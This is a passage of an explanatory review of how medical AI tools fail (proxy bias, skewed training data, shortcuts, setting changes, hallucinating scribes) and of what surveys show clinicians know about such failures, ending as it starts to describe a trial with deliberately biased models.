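# Clinicians' understanding of AI model limitations and its effect on human oversight

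## How medical AI fails and what clinicians are expected to catch

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates something about a patient from data, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer or how likely an infected patient is to develop organ failure. In most uses, the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Hospitals and regulators treat this human oversight, in which a person reviews the AI system's output and can reject or correct it, as a safeguard. How well this safeguard works depends on what mistakes the software makes and whether a person looking at one output at a time could recognise them.

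Medical AI tools fall into three broad groups. Image readers take an X-ray, scan or tissue slide and return a score or a marked region. In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system meant to replace the second reader. Risk scores turn a patient's record into a number. Some run in the background of the hospital's record software, and others are short checklists that a doctor fills in on a website. Large language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of it, can suggest a diagnosis from a written history. They are also used as "ambient scribes", which draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation.

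Clinicians check image-analysis software, draft notes and risk scores against different things. A radiologist can look at the same image the software analyzed, and a doctor reading a draft note was present for the conversation it records. A risk score is harder to check because it condenses many entries in the record into one number and predicts an event that has not happened yet.

### Random error and systematic bias

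All of these tools make mistakes, which can be random errors scattered across cases or systematic bias, where errors fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient or image. Suppose two models each misread 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays. The first model's mistakes are spread across all patients, while the second makes 40 of its 50 on the 100 patients who have pacemakers. Both models are 95% accurate, but the second is wrong for 40% of the pacemaker patients and about 1% of the rest. Only subgroup performance, meaning accuracy measured separately for each group of patients, reveals this difference.

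A clinician who knows that a model systematically errs on patients with pacemakers can review those cases more slowly, while one who doesn't know has to infer the pattern from a handful of cases. Random errors follow no such pattern, so a reviewer can only stay alert on every case. Surveys can show how many clinicians know about a model's systematic biases, which have a few well-documented origins.

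### A poor stand-in for the target

Developers often train a model to predict a recorded measure that is only a substitute for what clinicians care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted next year's medical costs from last year's insurance claims.

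Predicting costs instead of illness put Black patients at a disadvantage, though it looked harmless because sick people cost more. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, for reasons that probably include barriers to reaching care and lower trust in it. A model that predicted costs correctly therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. In a simulation without that gap, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer had left race out of the inputs, and anyone comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because at the median score Black patients cost $5,147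 and White patients $4,995.

When this score put a patient above the 55th percentile, the system showed the patient's primary care doctor background from the record and asked whether the patient should join the program. The group that enrolled was 19.2% Black. Drawing patients at random from each score level would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each level would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. The doctors may have corrected even less, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is well within chance (P = 0.83) and eligibility rules also affected who enrolled. The data, which cover 2013 to 2015, don't record what the doctors knew about how the score worked, so they show that review left the bias largely in place but not why.

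### Unrepresentative training data

A model has less to learn from when its training data includes few patients from a particular group. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Larrazabal and colleagues as showing that demographic imbalance in medical image datasets produced biased diagnostic classifiers.

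This kind of imbalance is common. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and checklists on MDCalc, a website that many doctors use at work. Participants in the development studies were 73% White and 55% male. Of the 374 instruments with usable figures on sex, 242 were developed with more men than women. Some gaps arise after enrolment. The team behind the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist for deciding who needs a brain scan after an injury, dropped patients it could not reach for follow-up, and people with unstable housing or no phone are harder to reach. Obra and colleagues call this potential bias because they measured who was in the data but not whether the instruments err more often for those who were missing.

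### Shortcuts

A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a protocol for testing software that grades prostate biopsies, explains how. Suppose one hospital sees more aggressive cancers and digitises its slides on a scanner that gives images a characteristic look. That look then predicts aggressive cancer. A model that learns the look scores well when the test images come from the same hospitals, but does badly on images where the look no longer predicts aggressive cancer.

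The standard example of a shortcut is DeGrave and colleagues' finding, summarised in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), that models built to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays could rely on text markers and artefacts at the image border, which have no medical meaning. *RoentMod* (2026) lists other cues that chest X-ray models pick up, including pacemakers and tubes. Models can also estimate age, sex and body size from the image, and using these as shortcuts can bias a model against a group. For example, a model may lean towards reporting an enlarged heart in older patients because the condition is more common at that age.

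Shortcuts are hard to detect. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested for them by covering parts of medical images and measuring how well models still performed. The test gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays, but accuracy gave no such sign on eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The paper also warns that a map of the regions a model relied on can highlight the correct part of the eye even when the model uses the wrong feature within it. Seeing a sensible region highlighted therefore gives a clinician little evidence that the model's reasoning was sound.

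### A change of setting

Models also fail when patients or equipment differ from those in their training data, which Veritti, Rubinato and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the mask*, call distributional shift. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital record software. It was designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

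*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

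Epic's sepsis model is a less clear example of a change in setting than its reputation suggests, because much of its drop in accuracy came from a poor proxy for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician ordered treatment or tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted.

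*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the effect of setting because it applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across them. Epic's second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A doctor who used the same threshold at both would misjudge scores at one or the other. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

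Kelly and colleagues used images from 2016 to set their breast screening system's threshold for recalling a woman, then ran it silently in two London services in 2023. It recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so the problem was the threshold. The team reset it after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They caught the problem by tracking recall rates over thousands of women, and even then drift was hard to detect because the mix of patients varied so much from week to week.

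### Fabricated text

Language models can hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the consultation or the record, a failure that older tools do not have. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations. These included medications, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed. The 47% includes anyone who had ever noticed a hallucination, so it is a poor measure of how many notes contained one. A fifth of those who reported hallucinations found them frequent. Sixteen percent of respondents had noticed bias, with drafts drifting towards particular diagnoses and their textbook features.

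Some of these errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language draft that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). The same clinic once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note, after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. This error is more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor would write. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, since a missing symptom leaves nothing on the page to question. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) judged their scribe safe provided that someone examined each note before filing it, which makes the safeguard depend entirely on that person's attention.

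### How large subgroup differences are now

The cost-based score and the first sepsis model are past examples, and not every current tool has a bias that large. Several recent evaluations found little bias. Kelly and colleagues, a team that includes Google staff, compared their system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms and saw no notable differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports the same for 45,602 women. Wong and colleagues found no major disparity by age, sex, race or ethnicity in the second sepsis model.

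These results are only partly reassuring. Cancer is rare in screening, so even a very large study has few cancers in its smaller subgroups. In the second-reader study, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that, for women of mixed ethnicity, the share of cancers the AI found was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's, with a margin of error from no difference to 16 points. Comparing the AI with human readers also cannot reveal weaknesses they share.

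Other evaluations do find gaps between racial and ethnic groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined mammograms from women with earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a small metal marker left in the breast. In the clip group, its counts imply false alarms in 6.1% of cancer-free examinations of White women and 9.8% of those of all other women. In the surgery group, the rates were 6.5% and 8.6%. These rates are not adjusted for age, which also differed between false alarms and correct results. Ojukwu and colleagues reviewed 27 US studies and report lower accuracy for Black and Hispanic patients in several, but the review deserves little weight because it includes narrative reviews and studies of tools that do not read images, both of which its own criteria exclude.

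Whether language models show bias depends heavily on the task. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten model configurations 1,152 invented case histories, changing details such as race and gender while keeping the wording of the symptoms identical. When the history plainly described anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost every time, regardless of the patient's identity. When the history was vague, identity mattered a great deal. The odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and more than nine times as high for Latine patients. Women's odds of an anorexia diagnosis were less than half of men's, the reverse of the familiar human stereotype, so a clinician relying on that stereotype would have misjudged the direction of the bias. Because the vague histories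 had no single correct diagnosis, the experiment could measure inconsistency between patients but not count errors.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, used the same method on 286 published radiology cases that did have a known answer. GPT-5, working from text, was right 80.5% to 82.3% of the time across every combination of race, sex and prompt. The researchers found ten significant differences by race and concluded that the three models they tested were biased. But they made 216 such comparisons without correcting for the number, and chance alone would produce about eleven significant differences at the usual 5% threshold, so their data are consistent with small differences or none.

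Across these studies, the large shifts appear in psychiatric judgements made with little information, and the small ones in tasks with a definite answer. The studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that ambiguity is the cause. Ambiguity is still a plausible concern for oversight, because clinicians have the least basis for overruling the AI when a case is ambiguous.

### What successful review would look like

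A reviewer can err by following AI advice that is wrong, called over-reliance, or by rejecting advice that is right, called under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it, is one explanation for over-reliance. An override is a decision to depart from the AI's output, and it can correct an error or introduce one.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that oversight needs stated criteria for success, and they offer two. Under the first, review succeeds if the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone, which means the clinician adds something. Under the second, it succeeds if together they do no worse than the clinician alone, which means the AI does no harm.

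A clinician working with an AI can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time alone and 86% of the time with an AI that is itself right 90% of the time. The pair passes the second test but fails the first, because the clinician has overruled some good advice. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 50% and the pair's falls to 68%, the clinician has caught enough errors to pass the first test, but patients would have done better without the AI. A hospital that uses only one test could judge either case a success, depending on which test it uses.

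Both tests also use averages, which can hide a systematic failure in one group of patients. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of 900 patients and 60% of another 100, and a clinician who would be right for 88% of either group accepts whatever the AI suggests. Overall accuracy is 91.5%, which passes the second test because it is above the clinician's own 88%, but accuracy for the 100 patients has fallen from 88% to 60%. Running the test separately for each group would reveal this, given enough cases. A single clinician seldom has enough. With false alarm rates like those in the biopsy clip study, 100 cancer-free examinations in each group would yield about ten false alarms in one group and six in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find such patterns than a doctor working under time pressure,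 because they can follow a model's results across many patients.

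## What surveys show clinicians know about AI and bias

A clinician who sees too few cases to spot a pattern of errors has to learn about it another way, such as from training, published evaluations or whoever monitors the tool. Surveys are the main evidence on how much clinicians have learned, but they measure "AI knowledge" in different ways. Some researchers ask doctors how well informed they feel, some ask them to pick the right definition of AI, and some ask whether they worry about bias. A doctor could score well on all of these measures without knowing which patients a particular tool gets wrong.

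### How researchers measure knowledge

Most surveys ask clinicians to rate their own knowledge of AI. *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (Cofini, Muselli and colleagues, 2026) asked 587 Italian physicians whether theirs was absent, basic, intermediate or advanced. Of these, 64.8% chose basic, 21.6% absent and 2.2% advanced. These answers show how well prepared doctors feel, but they are a poor guide to what doctors know because "basic" means different things to different people.

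AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the skill to judge their output. Most scales meant to measure it are longer self-ratings, in which respondents rate their agreement with a series of statements and researchers add up the ratings. A few items mention bias, such as "I can identify potential biases in the data used by the AI model", which Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. A medical student can agree with that statement without ever having identified a bias. The item also covers only bias in the data. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was flawed because of what it predicted, so a doctor who checked its inputs for bias could have missed the problem.

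Tests with right answers avoid a problem with self-ratings, which can reflect confidence rather than knowledge. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* used both methods on the same members of the public. Participants rated their agreement with "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence" and then took a test of 31 multiple-choice questions. One question was "What makes AI intelligent?", and the wrong answers included "AI has an artificial brain". However, this question tests a textbook definition.

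Tests for clinicians can be even easier. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, 87% of 154 medical students, interns and residents correctly chose "computer systems that simulate human intelligence" as the definition of AI. The alternatives included a robot performing surgery and software for hospital logistics. Being able to rule those out doesn't help someone catch an X-ray that AI has misread. A test relevant to oversight would describe a tool and ask which patients' results need a second look, but no survey discussed in this section included one.

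Researchers can also name a risk and ask whether it worries the respondent. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese physicians how far they agreed that "AI algorithm flaws cause healthcare bias". Agreement shows that a doctor finds the risk plausible once someone has pointed it out, but not whether the doctor would have thought of it alone or could say whom the bias affects. Open interviews are better at showing what doctors think of unprompted, but they reach few people, and a doctor who doesn't mention bias in a half-hour conversation may still know about it.

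### What the pooled surveys add up to

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees from more than 62 countries. Of the 76 surveys that assessed knowledge of AI, 66 asked respondents to rate themselves and only 10 used objective tests, which scored statements about how AI is defined and used. From the studies that sorted respondents into levels, the reviewers estimated that 19.6% of physicians and trainees have high knowledge of AI, 48% medium and 36.3% low.

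These percentages add up to more than 100 because each comes from a different set of studies, with 28 for high knowledge, 23 for medium and 40 for low. The more serious weakness is that the studies' results differ by more than chance would produce, which is called heterogeneity. It is usually measured with I², which estimates the share of the variation between studies that sampling error cannot explain. Hwang and colleagues treated values above 75% as high, and theirs ranged from 97.5% to 98.8%.

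An I² near 100% can come from even modest differences between surveys, because large surveys have small margins of error. Here the differences were so large that an average doesn't describe any actual group of doctors. In 19 of the 53 studies the reviewers graded, about half the respondents had low knowledge, while in six at least three-quarters had high knowledge.

The reviewers separated physicians from trainees, and then split the results by country and by specialty, but none of this reduced the spread much. The wording of the questions is an obvious possible cause, and the Italian survey shows how much it could matter. In that survey, 86.4% of physicians have low knowledge if "basic" counts as low, but 21.6% do if it counts as medium. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, describes another survey in which 47% of hospital physicians in northern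 Italy called their knowledge "mild", 30% "poor" and 15% "good". Those labels can't be merged in a principled way with the ones Cofini and colleagues used.

Every study in the review also used a convenience sample, usually a mailing list of a professional society or hospital, and 99 of the 115 acknowledged that people with strong views about AI or more experience with it might be more likely to answer. If enthusiasts and experienced users dominated the samples, the surveys would overstate how much doctors in general know. The review's search ended in December 2024, so the answers predate much of the recent growth in AI use.

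The pooled figures therefore support only the loose conclusion that, in most surveys, most doctors don't claim to know a great deal about AI. The underlying surveys did not measure how many doctors could recognise a biased model, so 19.6% is not an estimate of that. The 55 studies that looked at depth of knowledge consistently found a moderate grasp of concepts and little technical understanding.

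In the review's studies that compared knowledge with attitudes, doctors with more conceptual knowledge of AI were more receptive to it. This may only mean that enthusiasts read more about AI or rate their own knowledge more highly. In 18 studies, a majority of respondents (64% to 86%) agreed that a physician who disagrees with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. The case was hypothetical, and it assumes that the physician has formed a separate view and noticed the disagreement.

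### Whether self-ratings track knowledge

A large survey from China gives reason to doubt clinicians' ratings of their own AI knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,125 gastroenterologists the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale for Medical Students, which has 22 statements and total scores from 22 to 110. The median score was 82. Doctors with only a bachelor's degree had a median of 89, compared with 79 for those with a master's and 83 for those with a doctorate. A gap of four to five points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as job title, training and use of AI.

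The researchers speculate that doctors with more education judge themselves more strictly. Careless answering may also have contributed. In central China the upper quartile of scores was 110, the maximum, so at least a quarter of doctors there gave themselves top marks on all 22 statements. Among doctors with a bachelor's degree, the upper quartile was 109.25. The team discarded 26 questionnaires that had the lowest rating for every statement but kept those that had the highest rating for every statement. Some top scores may be sincere, but others probably come from people who carelessly clicked the same answer each time.

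In a statistical check, the doctors' answers also did not divide cleanly into the scale's four categories, which are cognition (understanding AI), ability, vision and ethics. This weakens the finding that the gastroenterologists felt strongest on ethics and weakest on cognition. The researchers state that the scale did not objectively assess whether a doctor can identify model bias or verify an AI's output.

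After adjustment, doctors who used AI almost every day scored eight points higher than those who rarely or never used it, and doctors with some AI training scored 7.6 points higher than those without. Use and training may have taught them something, but it is equally possible that confident doctors seek out both, or that familiarity makes people feel competent whether or not they get better at spotting mistakes.

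Interviews in Poland also suggest that people overrate their knowledge of AI. In *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* (2026), 6 of 13 interview sources indicated that many people who claim to know a lot about AI have only a popular-science understanding of it. A hospital manager in the same study argued that real knowledge makes people more critical of AI. If both are right, a survey that relies on self-rating groups people who know enough to be critical with people who are only confident in their knowledge. That might explain why self-rated knowledge in the Polish survey had almost no correlation with the obstacles to AI that respondents perceived. *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* (2026) found a similarly weak link between feeling informed and feeling enthusiastic, with 76.4% of respondents excited about AI's effect on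 medicine and 20.3% feeling well informed about it.

Cofini and colleagues tested physicians' judgment as well as asking them to rate their own knowledge. They described a 32-year-old patient with fever, fatigue, swollen lymph nodes and a genital ulcer, and showed physicians three diagnoses that ChatGPT had proposed. The 529 respondents rated their agreement with each diagnosis from 1 to 5, averaging 4.07 for the correct one and 2.57 and 1.82 for the wrong ones. Most of these physicians had described their knowledge of AI as basic or absent, so doctors can evidently reject some wrong suggestions using medical knowledge alone.

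However, the exercise was easy. Physicians saw the right answer beside the wrong ones, whereas a doctor at work may see a single wrong suggestion. Three clinicians had also screened ChatGPT's output beforehand and removed anything medically unsound. And one case cannot show whether a doctor would notice that an AI errs more often on one kind of patient. That would require a study in which the same clinicians complete a self-rating and a test on biased output. Cofini's team did not attempt this, and the gastroenterology survey team calls for performance-based tests of this general kind.

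### Use has grown faster than training

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the question on use had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. An AMA press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the better-known figure that 81% of physicians use AI, but this includes another 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

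Those 9% matter for oversight because doctors cannot deliberately review the output of a tool they don't know is there. The proportion may be higher elsewhere. *Optimistic and ambivalent attitudes toward clinical artificial intelligence* surveyed 260 physicians, nurses and technicians at a public hospital in Türkiye and found that 35.4% were uncertain whether their workplace used AI systems.

American doctors reported using AI mostly for work with text. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, reported by 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably leave out risk scores that run in the background and that nobody thinks of as AI.

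Training has lagged behind. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source. Of the 73% who had received some, only 11% reported "a lot", or about 8% of all who answered. The question covered the amount of training from sources such as medical schools, employers and AI companies, but not its content, so a session on operating an ambient scribe would count just as a lecture on bias would. Almost all respondents (92%) wanted more training.

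Surveys in other countries show the same gap. Among the Chinese gastroenterologists, 64% used AI in medical practice and 38% had received training. For *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Al Kindi, Al Sumry and colleagues (2025) surveyed 146 physicians at a university hospital in Oman. They found that 70.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar model, though not necessarily for patient care, and 89% had no formal training in these models. In the Turkish hospital, 6.2% of staff had formal AI training.

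The AMA published no results on bias. It may have asked about it, since its description of the survey's methods lists equity among the topics under AI's perceived impact. But equity is not among the ten effects in the published results on impact, which include work efficiency and patient privacy. The most prominent recent survey of American doctors therefore doesn't show how many know that a model can work less well for one group of patients than another.

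The survey suggests that doctors expect a trusted body to find such failures. When asked what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88% said it was important that such a body validate the tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. They ranked surveillance of tools already on the market second among seven regulatory measures, behind clear rules on liability. That preference fits poorly with a system that relies on the individual doctor's review as the safeguard.

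### Differences by profession, seniority and country

Nurses also tend to rate their knowledge low. Henderson Betkus, Banner and colleagues surveyed 228 nurses in 2023 for *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (2026), and 56.8% of those who answered described their understanding of AI as fair or none. Asked about professional accountability, 77.7% worried about accepting a wrong recommendation from an AI and 73.8% about dismissing a right one. These nurses knew that AI can be wrong and that a reviewer can rely on it too much or too little, but their answers do not show whether they knew when to expect an error.

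The nurses in *Nurses' knowledge, attitudes, and perceived challenges toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026) knew more about the applications and advantages of AI than about its definition and disadvantages. The researchers attribute this to nurses' daily work, which shows them what a tool does for them but seldom how it works. *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses' acceptance* summarises earlier studies in which many nurses recognised ethical issues with AI but varied in how deeply they understood them and how ready they were to act. These findings do not show that nurses know less than doctors, because the two groups did not answer the same survey questions.

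Senior clinicians show little advantage over junior ones in these surveys. *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals* compared 95 consultants and specialists, 148 residents and 239 medical students. About 34% of the consultants and specialists agreed that they had a basic understanding of how AI works, versus 45% of residents and 44% of students. The groups' average scores across all the knowledge items were nearly the same. Among the Chinese gastroenterologists, the most junior grade had a median score of 88 and the most senior 80, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as education, training and use.

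These are all self-ratings, and older doctors may be more modest about technology. Still, the ratings give no evidence that years of practice teach a doctor how AI fails, although hospitals often rely on seniority as a mark of sound judgement. Specialty may matter more than experience. Hwang and colleagues report that radiologists and pathologists, whose fields have adopted more AI, have greater conceptual and technical knowledge of it than other physicians.

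Comparisons between countries are nearly meaningless. The Turkish results (64.6% basic knowledge, 23.1% none) almost match the Italian ones, but one survey included nurses and technicians and the other only physicians. Chinese gastroenterologists scored higher on the readiness scale than doctors elsewhere, but the researchers warn against interpreting this as greater knowledge because the surveys differed in year, specialty, recruitment and language. Even within China, doctors in the central region scored 5.4 points higher than those in the richer east after adjustment. The central region's many perfect scores are a more likely explanation than better education.

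### What doctors answer when a survey names bias

Several surveys asked about bias directly. In the largest, *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues, 2025), American academic physicians could choose any number of reservations about AI from a list. The table compares the result with those from China and Oman.

| Survey | Respondents | Concerned about bias | Most common concern |
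|---|---|---|---|
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues | 941 US academic physicians, 2023 | 62% | Clinical errors by AI (78.9%) |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 600 physicians in China, 2024 | 54.7% | Commercial use of patient data (76%) |
| Al Kindi and colleagues | 146 physicians at one hospital in Oman, 2024 | 32.9% | Reliability (43.8%) |

The surveys measured awareness of bias in different ways, so their results don't show that American doctors are twice as aware of it as Omani ones. The American option referred to AI "replicating and perpetuating human biases", the Chinese physicians rated their agreement with a statement, and the Omani physicians named their concerns about language models in particular. The samples are also hard to interpret. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues recruited through the coordinators of residency programmes. Of the 4,405 coordinators contacted, 645 confirmed that they had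 passed the survey on, and it is not known how many doctors received it but did not respond. In every survey, bias ranked below some other worry.

The word "bias" also covers more than systematic error by a model. A doctor who fears that AI will replicate human prejudice is thinking of problems like the cost-based score's unequal outcomes, but might not think of a model that fails on patients with pacemakers or on images from an unfamiliar scanner, because those failures involve no human prejudice. In the Chinese study, the researchers described fairness mainly as the uneven distribution of AI between regions, and more physicians agreed that uneven adoption widens the digital divide (63.3%) than that flawed algorithms cause bias. A respondent could hold either view without having heard that a model's performance can differ between groups of patients.

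Concern about bias varies slightly with background. Chinese physicians with specialised AI training scored 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale of fairness concerns than those with none. This may be because doctors who already worry about AI are more likely to seek training. Experiments are needed to test whether training helps clinicians catch errors.

In Oman, 41.9% of senior physicians and 26.2% of juniors named bias in a survey about ChatGPT. These figures most likely measure worry about bias rather than experience of it, because the counts behind them, 26 seniors and 22 juniors, add up to exactly the 48 physicians who listed bias as a concern. Al Kindi and colleagues instead describe the result as senior physicians perceiving bias in ChatGPT's output more often, which would mean they had seen it happen. The difference is only just significant (P = 0.045), and the published table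 shows only the comparisons that reached significance.

None of these surveys asked doctors whether they knew that a model can be systematically less accurate for some patients, or asked them to name a tool and a group it works badly for. A 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA*, described in the next section, included a question close to the first. The 62% is best read as the share of a self-selected group of academic physicians who recognised bias as a legitimate worry when they saw it on a list.

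### What comes up in conversation

Interviews give a very different impression. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals in the English West Midlands, mostly general practitioners, but also nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians. The participants discussed a fictional patient with several long-term illnesses who needed an antidepressant, and a planned AI tool that would help choose one. Only one participant raised the concern that bias in the training data could worsen inequalities.

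That participant, a general practitioner, understood the problem well. The doctor explained that affluent men come forward for screening more often, so more of them are diagnosed with prostate cancer, and an AI trained on those diagnoses might rate them as most at risk. This is the same kind of error as using cost to stand in for illness.

The others worried about different things. Fourteen of the 20 feared that AI might give inaccurate or dangerous answers, and six were concerned about the quality of the coded records an AI would learn from. Poor coding can cause systematic bias if it is worse for some patients than for others, so these six had raised a possible cause of bias without mentioning bias itself. Fifteen were unsure what AI is or how it differs from the calculators they already use. Some participants thought bias was unlikely to be a problem or hoped that AI would counteract the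 biases of human clinicians.

Comparing one in 20 with 62% exaggerates the gap between prompted and unprompted awareness. The Americans worked at academic institutions and thought about AI in general, while the British participants mostly worked in primary care and were considering a specific prescribing decision. Twenty people is also a very small sample. Even if Cooper and colleagues had drawn them at random, one in 20 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Several participants also expressed a view on bias without sharing the concern, so the figure measures concern about bias rather than awareness of it. The contrast still shows that the method matters, because ticking "bias" on a list is much easier than thinking of it while deciding how to treat a patient.

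These clinicians had a similarly general idea of oversight. Sixteen of the 20 insisted that an experienced clinician must have the final say, yet 11 said they would be comfortable trusting the tool when it suggested a familiar course of action. One general practitioner expected not to double-check it at all, assuming it had passed through proper governance. But a biased suggestion can look familiar, particularly if the bias comes from how doctors have treated similar patients in the past.

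Participants raise bias far more often when they know the study is about it. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), also based on British interviews, reports that bias was a persistent worry among clinicians, administrators and developers. The topic presumably primed them and may have attracted people who already had views on it. Their answers were still more specific than any recorded by questionnaire. A radiology specialist said that AI caught typical tumours but missed rare ones, and guessed that the training data had included too few of them.

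A biomedical scientist in the same study described a blood-analysis system that under-read certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups. Oversight needs this kind of specific knowledge about which tool errs, how it errs and which patients are affected. The scientist said that, as a result, staff "had to double-check everything".

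## Experiments with deliberately biased models

The laboratory staff who double-checked every blood result knew which patients their analyser got wrong, but most clinicians who use a biased tool probably won't know which patients it gets wrong. A survey cannot show what they do when the tool's advice is wrong, so researchers can build a model with a known bias, show its output to clinicians and count the mistakes that get through. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this with 457 clinicians from 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They also tested a remedy that regulators had recommended, which is to accompany the AI's output with an explanation that indicates what the output is based on.

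### How the trial worked

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. Between April 2022 and January 2023 they completed an online vignette study, in which clinicians assess written cases instead of live patients. All nine cases described patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs cannot keep the blood's oxygen and carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, the clinicians saw symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then made three separate judgements, because a patient could have more than one condition: how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of judgements that agreed with the reference diagnosis.

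Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI to set a baseline. In the next six, an AI model gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model in three of these cases and a systematically biased one in the other three, and participants did not know which they were seeing. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the AI's scores alone and 226 to see the scores with explanations.

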